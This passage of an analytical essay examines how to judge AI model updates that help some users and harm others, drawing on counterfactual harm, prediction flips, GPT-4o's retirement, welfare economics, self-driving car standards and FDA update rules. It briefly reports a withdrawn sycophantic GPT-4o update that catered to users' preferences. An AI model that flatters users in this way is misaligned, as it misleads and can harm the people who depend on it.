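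Knowing more about the users does help, because one can calculate the limits for each kind of user and then average them, weighting each kind by its share of users. Suppose 80% of users have easy requests, on which success rises from 95% to 99%, and 20% have hard ones, on which it rises from 20% to 24%. The totals are still 80% and 84%, but the update can have harmed at most 1% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 4.8% of all users. Now suppose success on easy requests falls from 95% to 90% and success on hard ones rises from 20% to 60%. The totals are the same again, but the update must have harmed between 4% and 12% of all users.

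Kallus applied the method to an experiment with job counselling in France. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average chance of finding work within six months. The data were compatible with nobody being harmed until the analysis included information about the job-seekers. The lower limit on the share of people harmed was then above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have stayed unemployed because of the switch. The method can't identify them, but Kallus suggests looking first at the kinds of people for whom the estimated average effect is negative.

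### Harm compared with what would have happened

The size of each loss matters as well as the number of losers. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare each outcome with the one that a default action would have produced. When judging an update, the natural default is the old policy. Writing U for the value of an outcome to the user,

harm = E[max(0, U(old) − U(new))]

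benefit = E[max(0, U(new) − U(old))],

and the change in the average is benefit minus harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, 30 percentage points more than without treatment. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have survived without it.

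These two treatments would look the same in a trial. Survival is 50% without treatment and 80% with either one, so under Kallus's limits, either treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues need to know how the treatments work to assign a harm of 0 to one and 0.1 to the other. Developers seldom know as much about how an update will affect people's lives.

Where harm can be calculated, updates can be judged by a compromise between the average and a veto for every user. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the expected value, so λ sets how much extra a loss counts. For the ten users, Update 1 has a benefit of 0.9 and a harm of 0.1, and Update 5 has a benefit of 0.1 and no harm. Update 1 scores higher than Update 5 until λ reaches 7, when one point lost cancels eight points gained. At λ = 0 only the average matters, and as λ grows, any update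 that harms someone eventually falls below the old policy.

Penalizing harm differs from avoiding risk. In another example, an assistant manages Alice's investment and could add a guaranteed $10 to the return. An assistant that penalizes harm never lowers her expected return. One that penalizes variance treats the market's ups and downs as its own doing, so it never adds the $10 and instead shrinks or cancels the investment, which lowers her expected return.

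Avoiding harm may also require giving up little average benefit. For the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues estimated that a dose somewhat below the one with the best average effect would reduce harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. Near the best dose, the average effect hardly changes with the dose, while harm still rises steeply. These figures depend on the assumed model of how patients respond, but a developer who can adjust a single setting, such as how readily an assistant refuses, might find a similar trade-off.

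### Preventing and repairing flips

Since 2021, researchers have tried to use training to reduce flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. That year, Yan and colleagues proposed a method for image models, and Xie and colleagues studied the problem in language models. Xie and colleagues wanted the best new model with a flip rate of zero or below a fixed limit, but in practice they trained the new model to imitate the old one's outputs while learning the task. In 2024, a method called MUSCLE added a small trained component to language models and removed up to 40% of flips. Another method from that year mixes the old and new models' weights.

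*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) examines why flips happen in image classifiers. The margin is the distance between an example and the boundary where the model would choose another label. If an update shrinks that distance, a slight shift of the boundary can turn even a confident correct answer into a wrong one, so the method is designed to keep the distance large.

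Zhang returns to an explicit limit on lost correct answers, for a narrower kind of update. The update is meant to make a model that answers questions about images choose "none of the above" when no option is right. The original model stays unchanged, and a simple classifier uses its first output probabilities to estimate how likely the question is to have an answer. If the estimate is below a threshold, "none of the above" replaces the model's answer. Zhang uses separate data to set the threshold as high as the limit allows.

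| Method | Correct answers lost, of 5,626 questions | Wrong answers corrected | Correct use of "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 54.6% |
| Limit of zero | 0 | 0 | 61.9% |
| Limit of 0.5% | 8 | 0 | 74.1% |
| Same classifier, default threshold | 298 | 0 | 92.2% |
| Ordinary further training | 140 | 33 | 87.5% |

The zero limit gives up most of the possible improvement. The method can only withdraw answers, so it can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question. Setting the limit to zero on one set of data also doesn't ensure that no correct answers will be lost on another. On two other models, the same procedure lost two and four correct answers in the final test.

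Developers can also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested this selective fallback on updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ranked requests by warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the probabilities that the two models give to an answer, and returned the riskiest 10% to the old model. No sign worked best everywhere. They highlight three cases:

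- When Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2, low confidence caught 40% of the flips on school mathematics problems.
- When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, a comparison of the two models caught 31% of the flips on one set of programming problems.
- When Gemma 2 replaced Gemma 1.1, such a comparison caught 29% of the flips on another set.

Only the Gemma case gave a clear net gain. The gain was 1.8 percentage points, or three of 164 problems, because the fallback repaired five flips but lost two answers that only the new model got right. Sheng and Lu also chose the warning sign after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

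Fallback is difficult because a good update fixes more tasks than it breaks, so a signal that merely detects changed answers will send back more improvements than mistakes. Low confidence separates flips from other answers well among questions the old model is known to have solved, but in real use nobody knows which questions those are. On one general-knowledge test, it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time among questions the old model had solved, but only 59% to 63% of the time across all questions, where chance would give 50%.

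### Letting users keep the old version

Users' own judgment may be a better guide to which version suits them than any warning signal. If each person can choose, and chooses correctly, everyone gets the higher of their two scores. Offering Update 1 alongside the old policy would raise the ten users' average from 5.6 to 6.5, with only A1 staying on the old policy. Even offering Update 4 this way would raise the average to 5.9, because the seven users it harms could keep the old policy.

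OpenAI took away the option to keep using GPT-4o in ChatGPT when it rolled out GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that users protested about the new model's colder manner, not about bugs. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

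On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that newer models now had better personalities and settings for tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This is weak evidence that few people would be worse off, because 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people, and they had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for every new chat, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI later gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

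Software developers could use GPT-4o for longer through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI will shut down the last general text versions there on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. The company advises customers to run representative requests through both the old model and its replacement before switching. Customers can then look for flips in their own work, which OpenAI's average scores can't show.

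Letting users choose between the old and new versions protects those users, but not anyone else. Someone who wants help breaking into computers will prefer the version that refuses less. Even if only 1% of users stay with the old version, they may include a large share of those who want to misuse the system. A developer who has strengthened a model's safeguards therefore has a reason to withdraw the old version, even from people who would rather keep it.

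Users may also misjudge what is good for them. OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and critics thought the model was still too sycophantic afterward. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the argument that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because it had catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. Altman put the share of users with an unhealthy relationship to the chatbot at "way under" 1%. But ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so even a tenth of 1% would be 700,000 people.

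The campaign alone can't establish this, because people would also fight to keep a tool that served them well. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and lost the benefit of that effort when it disappeared without notice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on attachment research, which suggests that users were grieving a lost companion more than making a considered judgement that the new model was less capable. Both descriptions probably fit some of the protesters. Telling the two apart would require knowing how people fared in their work and health with each version, as well as which one they wanted.

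Finally, the developer may know that the old version has a fault it can't easily repair. OpenAI's official reason for retiring GPT-4o was low use, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites internal meetings where officials said the model's harmful effects were hard to contain and they preferred to move users to safer models. Repairing the fault would also change the policy, so people attached to the exact old behaviour might not accept the repaired version as the same model.

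Some supporters now want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. They could then keep the model without OpenAI having to run it, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw it if it proved dangerous. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends more limited measures, including gradual rollouts, clear retirement dates and a short period when both versions are available. These give people time to move their work and discover what the new version does worse, but anyone who still prefers the old version when that period ends loses it.

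## Who bears the harm that each criterion permits

When a developer withdraws the old version, anyone who was better off under it bears a loss. Each criterion permits some of these losses and forbids others. The table shows which of the five updates from the ten-user example each criterion permits, with no margin and the tail set at the worst 20%.

| Update | Average | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance | Worst 20% | Groups A and B | Every user | Who loses |
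|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | A1 loses 1 |
| 2 | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | A5 and A6 lose 1 each |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | B2 loses 2, B1 and B3 lose 1 each |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | A3, A4, A5, A6, B2, B3 and B4 lose 1 each |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | nobody |

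The average permits anyone to lose, as long as others gain at least as much in total. The tail average permits losses to people in the middle and at the top, and all seven people who lose under Update 4 start with a score of at least 5. First-order dominance permits people to lose if others move up to fill their places, as happens to three users in group B under Update 3. Group non-degradation permits losses within a group, and A1 can lose under Update 1 because the rest of group A gains.

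Choosing the update that passes the most tests would be a poor method. Update 3 passes four of the six tests, but group B loses four points under it. Update 1 passes only two, and one user loses one point. The tests also overlap, so passing one can guarantee passing another.

### Which criteria imply which

If no margin is allowed, per-user non-degradation implies all the other criteria. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, which implies that neither the average nor any tail average falls. Group non-degradation implies the average criterion if every user belongs to exactly one group and each group's share of the total stays the same.

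The condition about shares matters when an update attracts new users. Suppose the update raises group A's average from 6 to 6.2 and group B's from 5 to 5.2, while B grows from 40% of users to 70%. The overall average falls from 5.6 to 5.5, even though both groups are better served. A developer who sees only the overall average might cancel a good update.

Most of the converses fail, and the five updates provide the counterexamples:

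- Update 1 raises the overall average and both groups' averages but fails the tail test and both dominance tests. So neither the average nor group non-degradation implies any of those three.
- Update 2 has second-order dominance over the old policy but not first-order dominance.
- Update 3 has first-order dominance but fails for group B. No test that looks only at the sorted scores can therefore guarantee that a named group won't lose.
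- Update 4 raises the average of the worst 20% but lowers the overall average.

An update can pass every test except the last and still harm an individual. For example, an update that only swapped the scores of A1 and A6, who are both in group A, would pass those tests but lower A6's score from 9 to 2.

The implications still hold if every criterion has the same margin. If no user loses more than half a point, then no average, tail average or group average can fall by more than half a point. The implications may not hold when the margins differ, so Update 4 can pass a per-user test with a margin of one point and still fail an average test with no margin.

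### Reasons for accepting a loss

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of using the average. In 1953 he argued that someone with an equal chance of ending up in each person's position would choose the society with the highest average utility. In 1955 he reached a similar result without assuming equal chances. If individuals' preferences and society's preferences all obey the usual axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

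Both arguments are about utility, so they support averaging the scores only if a point matters equally to everyone. If A1's lost point under Update 1 meant a missed operation, Harsanyi's reasoning could count against the update.

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks wanted to assess economic changes without comparing people's utilities. In 1939 Kaldor proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, and Hicks took up the idea the same year. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. The repeal made bread cheaper at the landlords' expense. He thought it was a political question whether the landlords should actually be compensated.

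If users could transfer points to each other, this test would be the same as the average criterion. Under Update 3, group A gains eight points, so it could give group B the four points it loses and keep four. But A2 can't give B2 part of a better answer. The developer could offer B2 a refund or continued access to the old version. If B2 is fully compensated, nobody loses overall. If B2 gets nothing, it is hard to see why the mere possibility of compensation should make the loss acceptable. The economist Amartya Sen pressed this objection. Measuring gains in money also favours those who can pay. If group A consists of law firms and group B of students, A's gains will look large mainly because law firms have bigger budgets.

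People who dislike inequality may disagree about how much weight it deserves. But Anthony Shorrocks showed in 1983 that every inequality-averse welfare function ranks one income distribution at least as high as another exactly when the first has second-order dominance over the other. Updates 2, 3 and 5 meet this condition, so all such functions accept them.

Their agreement on Update 3 is less reassuring than it sounds because each of these functions is anonymous, meaning that its value stays the same when two people swap incomes. That is a reasonable way to compare two societies that nobody lives in yet, but it does not account for B2 already having a 5 and dropping to 3.

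The tail criterion resembles prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave this view its classic statement in his 1991 lecture on equality and priority. But a prioritarian gives some weight to everybody, while the tail average ignores everyone above the cut-off. Two prioritarians could also disagree about Updates 1 and 4 if one favoured the worst-off more strongly than the other. If the value of a score is its square root, the ten users' total is 23.2 under the old policy, 24.5 under Update 1 and 22.6 under Update 4, so Update 1 passes and Update 4 fails. If the value is minus one divided by the score, which favours the worst-off much more strongly, the totals are −2.16, −2.47 and −2.03, so Update 1 fails and Update 4 passes.

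Contractualists object to adding up gains and losses across people. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action, and compares objections one person at a time. In his best-known example, Jones, a worker, is getting painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station, and rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching.

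People who miss out on a gain can object too, so this argument doesn't quite support requiring that no user loses. Under Update 2, A6 would drop from 9 to 8. If the developer rejects the update, A1 stays at 2 instead of rising to 4, and A1 has the stronger complaint. A contractualist would probably approve Update 2, even though the per-user criterion blocks it.

Comparing complaints one at a time can also favor an update that lowers the average. None of the seven losers under Update 4 has a complaint as strong as A1's would be at staying on 2, so if Update 4 were the only alternative to the old policy, a strict contractualist might have to install it. But Update 2 is also available, and it helps A1 and B1 just as much while giving none of the ten a lower score than Update 4 would. Five of the seven losers could therefore object that their losses were unnecessary, which a developer who tests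 only one candidate against the old policy won't discover.

### Lower risk for everyone, certain harm to someone

Suppose a million people use an assistant that gives each of them a 2-in-10,000 chance per year of serious harm, such as following dangerous medical advice. An update halves each person's risk, so about 100 people a year suffer serious harm instead of about 200. If the updated assistant fails in different situations from the old one, nearly all of those 100 would have been safe without the update.

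The update benefits everyone if we judge it by the risks people face when the developer decides, which is the ex ante view. If we instead judge it by what eventually happens to each person, which is the ex post view, about 100 people are worse off than they would have been. Per-user non-degradation, as defined here, is an ex ante criterion because it compares expected scores. An ex post version would block almost any update to a widely used system, including this one, which prevents 100 injuries a year.

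*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* defends the ex ante view with the example of a traveller going from Egypt to South Africa. A friend advises him to fly because it is much safer than going by boat. The plane crashes, and a colleague who took the boat arrives safely. The advice was still good, because it improved the traveller's chances given what anyone could know at the time. On this view, a new safety feature is in a person's interest if it lowers their risk, whether or not they later have an accident.

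The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) accepts a limited version of this argument. It says that programming cars to minimize the number of crash victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. The programming would then have been in the interest even of those who later die, as long as nobody could identify them beforehand. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. However, it refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

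"In equal measure" is a demanding condition. An update that halved the risk for most people and cut it by a tenth for the rest would fail this condition but pass the per-user criterion. The commission doesn't explain why unequal reductions should be a problem if everyone's risk falls.

The ex ante argument also depends on how much the developer knows. If the developer knows how the ten scores will change under Update 1 but not whose they are, every user has a one-in-ten chance of losing a point and an expected gain of 0.8. Update 1 then seems to be in everyone's interest. Once the developer learns that the update handles Welsh badly and that A1 is the only user who writes in Welsh, A1's expected change is a loss of one point. A developer could make an update look good for everybody by not finding out whom it harms, so the argument should count only if the developer has made a reasonable effort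 to find out.

### Vetoes for those the old policy favoured

Protecting everyone's current score also protects any unfairness in the old policy. A5 and A6 have two of the three highest scores among the ten users, and between them they can block Update 2, which would raise A1 from 2 to 4. Perhaps they score so well only because the developer tuned the old policy for customers like them.

Reversing the order makes the objection stronger. If Update 2 had come first, the per-user criterion would forbid a change to the old policy, because A1, A2 and B1 would lose, so whichever of the two policies came first would stay. The old policy and the five updates make fifteen pairs, and in thirteen of them the per-user criterion forbids a switch in either direction. In the other two, Update 5 improves on the old policy and Update 2 improves on Update 4. A criterion that so often favours the existing policy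 needs a justification.

One reason is that people rely on what they have. Users who had built their work around GPT-4o lost more than a newcomer would miss by never having had it. This is a good argument for giving notice, helping people to move and perhaps compensating them, but a weaker one for a permanent veto. The disruption of moving is mostly temporary, while A1 would keep getting poor answers for as long as the old policy stayed in place. Reliance also doesn't protect every advantage. Someone who got high scores because the old policy helped them defraud people has no claim to keep those scores.

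A developer could also protect people only up to a certain level. Suppose the rule is that nobody may drop below 6, and that anyone already below 6 may not lose at all. Update 2 passes, because A5 and A6 still have a 7 and an 8. Updates 1, 3 and 4 fail. The choice of floor is hard to justify, and the result depends on it, since a floor of 8 would block Update 2 again.

People who stand to lose might also agree to it. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed a representative sample of people in Germany interactive pictures of traffic situations and asked how a self-driving car should move. Participants were willing to accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users. Positioning a car in a picture is easier than giving up a service one depends on, so this is only modest evidence that A5 and A6 would agree. But it suggests that asking may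 be worthwhile, and that developers shouldn't assume everyone would use a veto.

Another way to avoid this problem is to change the baseline. Using the old policy as the baseline protects, by definition, the people it favoured. If the baseline is instead what people would have had without any AI system, A5 and A6 can lose a point and still be far better off than the baseline. Standards for self-driving cars similarly use human driving as the baseline.

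### What the standards for self-driving cars require

Under the German commission's second rule, licensing automated driving is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. Like the average, this criterion concerns total harm, but it uses human driving as the baseline and requires an actual improvement. The German car industry has since adopted it as its main guide to acceptable safety, according to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*.

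Other rules in the German report limit how a car may reduce total harm. In an unavoidable accident, the car must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition. It must not offset victims against one another, and those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The report also calls for cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. But it sets no limit on how many cyclists or pedestrians may die compared with today, so it contains no group criterion of the kind discussed here.

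*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) starts from the German commission's goal of saving lives. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan) explains that many regulators banned bull bars, the heavy metal guards on the front of some cars, because they did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Software can shift risk in the same way without any visible change to the car, for example by driving slightly farther from a truck on one side and therefore slightly closer to a cyclist on the other. The effect on any one journey is tiny, but over millions of miles it changes who dies.

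Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, illustrate this with invented figures for two driving programs:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs easily meet the German requirement. They also satisfy a rule that no category may be worse off than under human driving, because one fewer cyclist dies even under Program B. Choosing between them requires a further principle about who should receive the benefits. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan do not propose one, and neither do Awad and colleagues. Both groups treat the acceptable division of risk as a question for the public and its regulators, and study people's preferences to inform the answer.

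*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by experts appointed by the European Commission, recommends that physical harm should not increase overall compared with conventional driving, and that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or passengers, should face greater risk. This is a non-degradation rule with no margin. Less congestion or pollution cannot make up for more injuries. The rule applies separately to "each new model or update", so a manufacturer can't use a good fleet average to hide a dangerous version.

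Their fifth recommendation, which bears on the choice between Programs A and B, is that manufacturers should reduce strong disparities in how much harm different road users suffer relative to the time they spend on the road. A car might slow down near cyclists and give them more space, even if this leaves less space for others, as long as total harm to those others does not rise above its baseline. Program B would make the existing inequality far worse, raising cyclists' share of deaths from 20% to 95%. Program A would also raise their share, but only to 25%.

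Britain's safety principles for automated vehicles are still in draft. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the principles to aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The government published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation was to run until 9 September 2026, and the final version was to go to Parliament in 2027.

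The first aim is an absolute standard of driving, which is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted. The second is a criterion about the total. The sixth draft principle adds that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is group non-degradation with an unspecified margin, because a proportionate increase would be allowed. The government explains the principle more strictly, saying that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The final text should make clear which version applies and what an increase has to be proportionate to.

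All three standards mainly compare automated vehicles with human driving, or with roads without automated vehicles. None directly compares an update with the version it replaces. Suppose a manufacturer replaces Program A with Program B. Total deaths stay at 20 and cyclists are still slightly safer than they were with human drivers, so the update passes both the German requirement and the EU experts' first recommendation. But cyclist deaths rise from 5 to 19, which is a severe failure for that group compared with the previous version. A regulator could catch this by applying the EU experts' first recommendation twice, once against human driving and once against the previous version.

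### Whether anyone could check the standards

Automated cars can compare favourably with human driving even when replacing the driver increases total harm. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the general fleet, where the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same new cars would be safer still with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. To guard against it, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues recommend comparing automated cars with conventional cars that have the same safety features, in similar weather and on similar roads.

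Koopman and Widen regard a positive balance of risks as necessary but insufficient. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. That trade may be unacceptable even though it saves a net 900 lives. In another example, deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. The safety charity RoSPA told the British government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

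Checking each group takes far more driving than checking the total. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is no deadlier than that would take about 220 million miles without a death. If cyclists account for a fifth of deaths, as in the example of the two programs, showing the same for cyclists alone would take about 1.1 billion miles. Strictly speaking, the count would have to start again with each new software version. This is why the EU experts also want data on near-collisions and sudden braking, and it is one reason the British government decided against a numerical target.

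The results for less severe crashes are encouraging. The British consultation document cites figures from Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, its vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. On these figures, the total and all three groups improved, so the German and EU criteria would give the same result. Because the figures pool many months of driving, they can't show whether any particular update made things worse for one of the groups.

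Better engineering may also make the conflict between groups smaller than Programs A and B suggest. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared a standard path-planning algorithm that ignored risk with a "selfish" one that minimized risk to the car itself and an "ethical" one designed to distribute risk fairly. The comparison used the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, so it combined a tail measure with a group measure. The algorithms that explicitly accounted for risk reduced it for all road users. It is therefore worth looking for an update that helps every group before choosing which group to make less safe.

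### People who never use the system

Road-safety statistics count pedestrians whether or not they ever ride in a self-driving car. But tests of AI assistants mostly count users and their tasks, so they leave out people who receive fraudulent emails, job applicants rejected by an employer's software, and people whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime.

Counting one such person can change every verdict in the table. Suppose Update 5 raises A2's score because the assistant now writes more persuasive sales letters, but lowers the score of an elderly neighbour who receives them from 6 to 3. None of the ten users loses. If the neighbour is counted as an eleventh person, the update lowers the average from 5.64 to 5.45 and the average of the worst 20% from 2.64 to 2.55. Both dominance tests and the per-person test then fail. Group non-degradation still passes for A and B, but fails if outsiders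 are counted as a group of their own.

The opposite error is just as likely. If a developer makes the assistant refuse to write manipulative letters, A2's score drops but the neighbour is safer, and a user-based test records only the drop. The stricter the test, the more often it will block updates meant to protect people other than the user.

Justice is another reason to give outsiders special protection. A2 chose the assistant, benefits from it and can stop using it, while the neighbour has done nothing and can't opt out. The German commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people reflects this idea. Koopman and Widen suggest building it into a car by forbidding the software, once it predicts that it will harm someone, to choose a manoeuvre that would harm anybody who was not already in danger. The car could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several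 passengers. They concede that this may not be the best strategy for saving lives, but think it defensible until people agree on a better one.

Manufacturers, however, have a commercial reason to favour passengers over pedestrians. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out that people may refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them to save others, in which case nobody gets the safety benefits. The participants in Krügel and Uhl's survey were more generous, but they were distributing small risks in everyday traffic. Buyers may react differently to a car that might kill them to save others.

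Some outsiders will only become road users later. Koopman and Widen describe a transfer of risk over time, in which a company puts cars on the road early, exposes today's road users to extra danger and uses what it learns to make later users safer. A criterion that added up all present and future harm might allow this, even though the people hit in the first year would get no benefit from the improvement.

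A developer can't survey everyone its system might affect, but it can measure particular harms to outsiders, such as successful fraud or false accusations, and refuse to let gains for users offset them. The ex ante argument can then apply to outsiders too, if their risk falls. It covers pedestrians near a safer car, for example, but not the neighbour.

When harm still occurs, some of the compensation that Kaldor and Hicks treated as only a possibility can actually be paid. The EU experts recommend fair payments to crash victims, through no-fault insurance if necessary. This works best when victims know what harmed them. A cyclist can usually tell which car was involved, but the neighbour may never learn that an AI system wrote the letter.

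## Applying a criterion to a long series of updates

A company that updates its assistant every few weeks has to judge dozens of updates. A test that is sound for a single update can still let the system get much worse over a long series, because small permitted losses add up and so do small chances of approving a bad update.

### Permitted losses add up

With no margin, all five criteria are transitive. If version 2 is no worse than version 1, and version 3 is no worse than version 2, then version 3 is no worse than version 1, as long as the users, groups and tasks stay the same. With a margin of m, the guarantee gets weaker at every step. After n updates it is only

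J(version n) ≥ J(version 0) − n·m,

so twenty updates that each lose up to 1 point can lose 20 points in total. The same happens to tail averages, group averages and individual users' scores.

Four of the policies in the ten-user example form such a chain. Update 1 averages 6.4, Update 3 averages 6.0, the old policy averages 5.6 and Update 4 averages 5.2. A developer with a margin of 0.5 could approve and install them in that order and lose 1.2 points in total. Margins expressed as ratios compound. If each update may raise the rate of serious failures by 10%, twenty updates can multiply that rate by 6.7.

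### Bio-creep

In a series of non-inferiority trials, each new drug may be slightly worse than the one approved before it and then become the reference for the next. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies whether the same could happen to medical software, which is much easier to change than a drug.

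In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed a new version of a diagnostic model at each of 200 points in time. The model had two scores: sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Every update was therefore acceptable, but every two consecutive updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points.

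In another simulation, with 100 time points, the proposals improved for the first 15 and then alternately worsened and improved in stretches of ten. The table shows the last approved version's specificity, averaged over 50 runs. Sensitivity was nearly the same in every case.

| Approval policy | Steady decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Test against the latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
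| Test against the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Test against all approved versions | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Testing against the latest version alone led to bio-creep in the first simulation, with about nine updates approved per run. Testing against the first version alone prevented that, but in the second simulation it led to the approval of about 42 updates, including many that undid earlier improvements. Only testing against all approved versions did well in both simulations.

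That policy is slower to approve good updates. When every proposal improved both scores by 4 points, its average specificity over the whole run was 75.3%, compared with 77.0% for testing against the latest version and 79.0% for approving everything. All three policies reached about 80% by the end.

A simpler remedy is to test each update against both the version in use and one fixed early version. The total loss since the early version then stays within m, however many updates follow. After a clear improvement, the developer should replace the early reference with a newer version, because otherwise later updates can gradually undo that improvement.

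These results assume that patients stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error control holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues had already simulated a case in which two versions alternated as the better one. Their policy of testing against all approved versions ended with a specificity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original model. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

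### What the FDA asks of successive versions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get advance approval for future updates by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and install them, and what effects they will have. The FDA labels these recommendations nonbinding. It reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer then needs no new submission for each change the plan describes.

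The plan must also address the accumulation of changes. According to a summary by the device developer StarFish Medical, the manufacturer must compare the modified model with the original and assess the combined effect of all the changes. A similar rule applies when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device on the grounds that it is equivalent to one with such a plan. The new device must be compared with the version authorized before any changes under the plan, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2023), a law firm's account of the statute and an earlier draft of the guidance.

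These rules set a fixed early baseline, which protects against bio-creep but not against losing later improvements, so a manufacturer's plan should also require comparing each update with the version in use. The plan also sets the acceptance thresholds, so the protection depends largely on how strict a threshold the manufacturer proposes and the FDA accepts.

China's regulator, the NMPA, also uses a baseline that stays fixed between registrations. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that an update based on new training data needs a new registration if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Small changes therefore can't add up indefinitely without triggering a new registration. But with little test data, even a large change may not be statistically significant, and so would not trigger a review.

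### Chances of error add up

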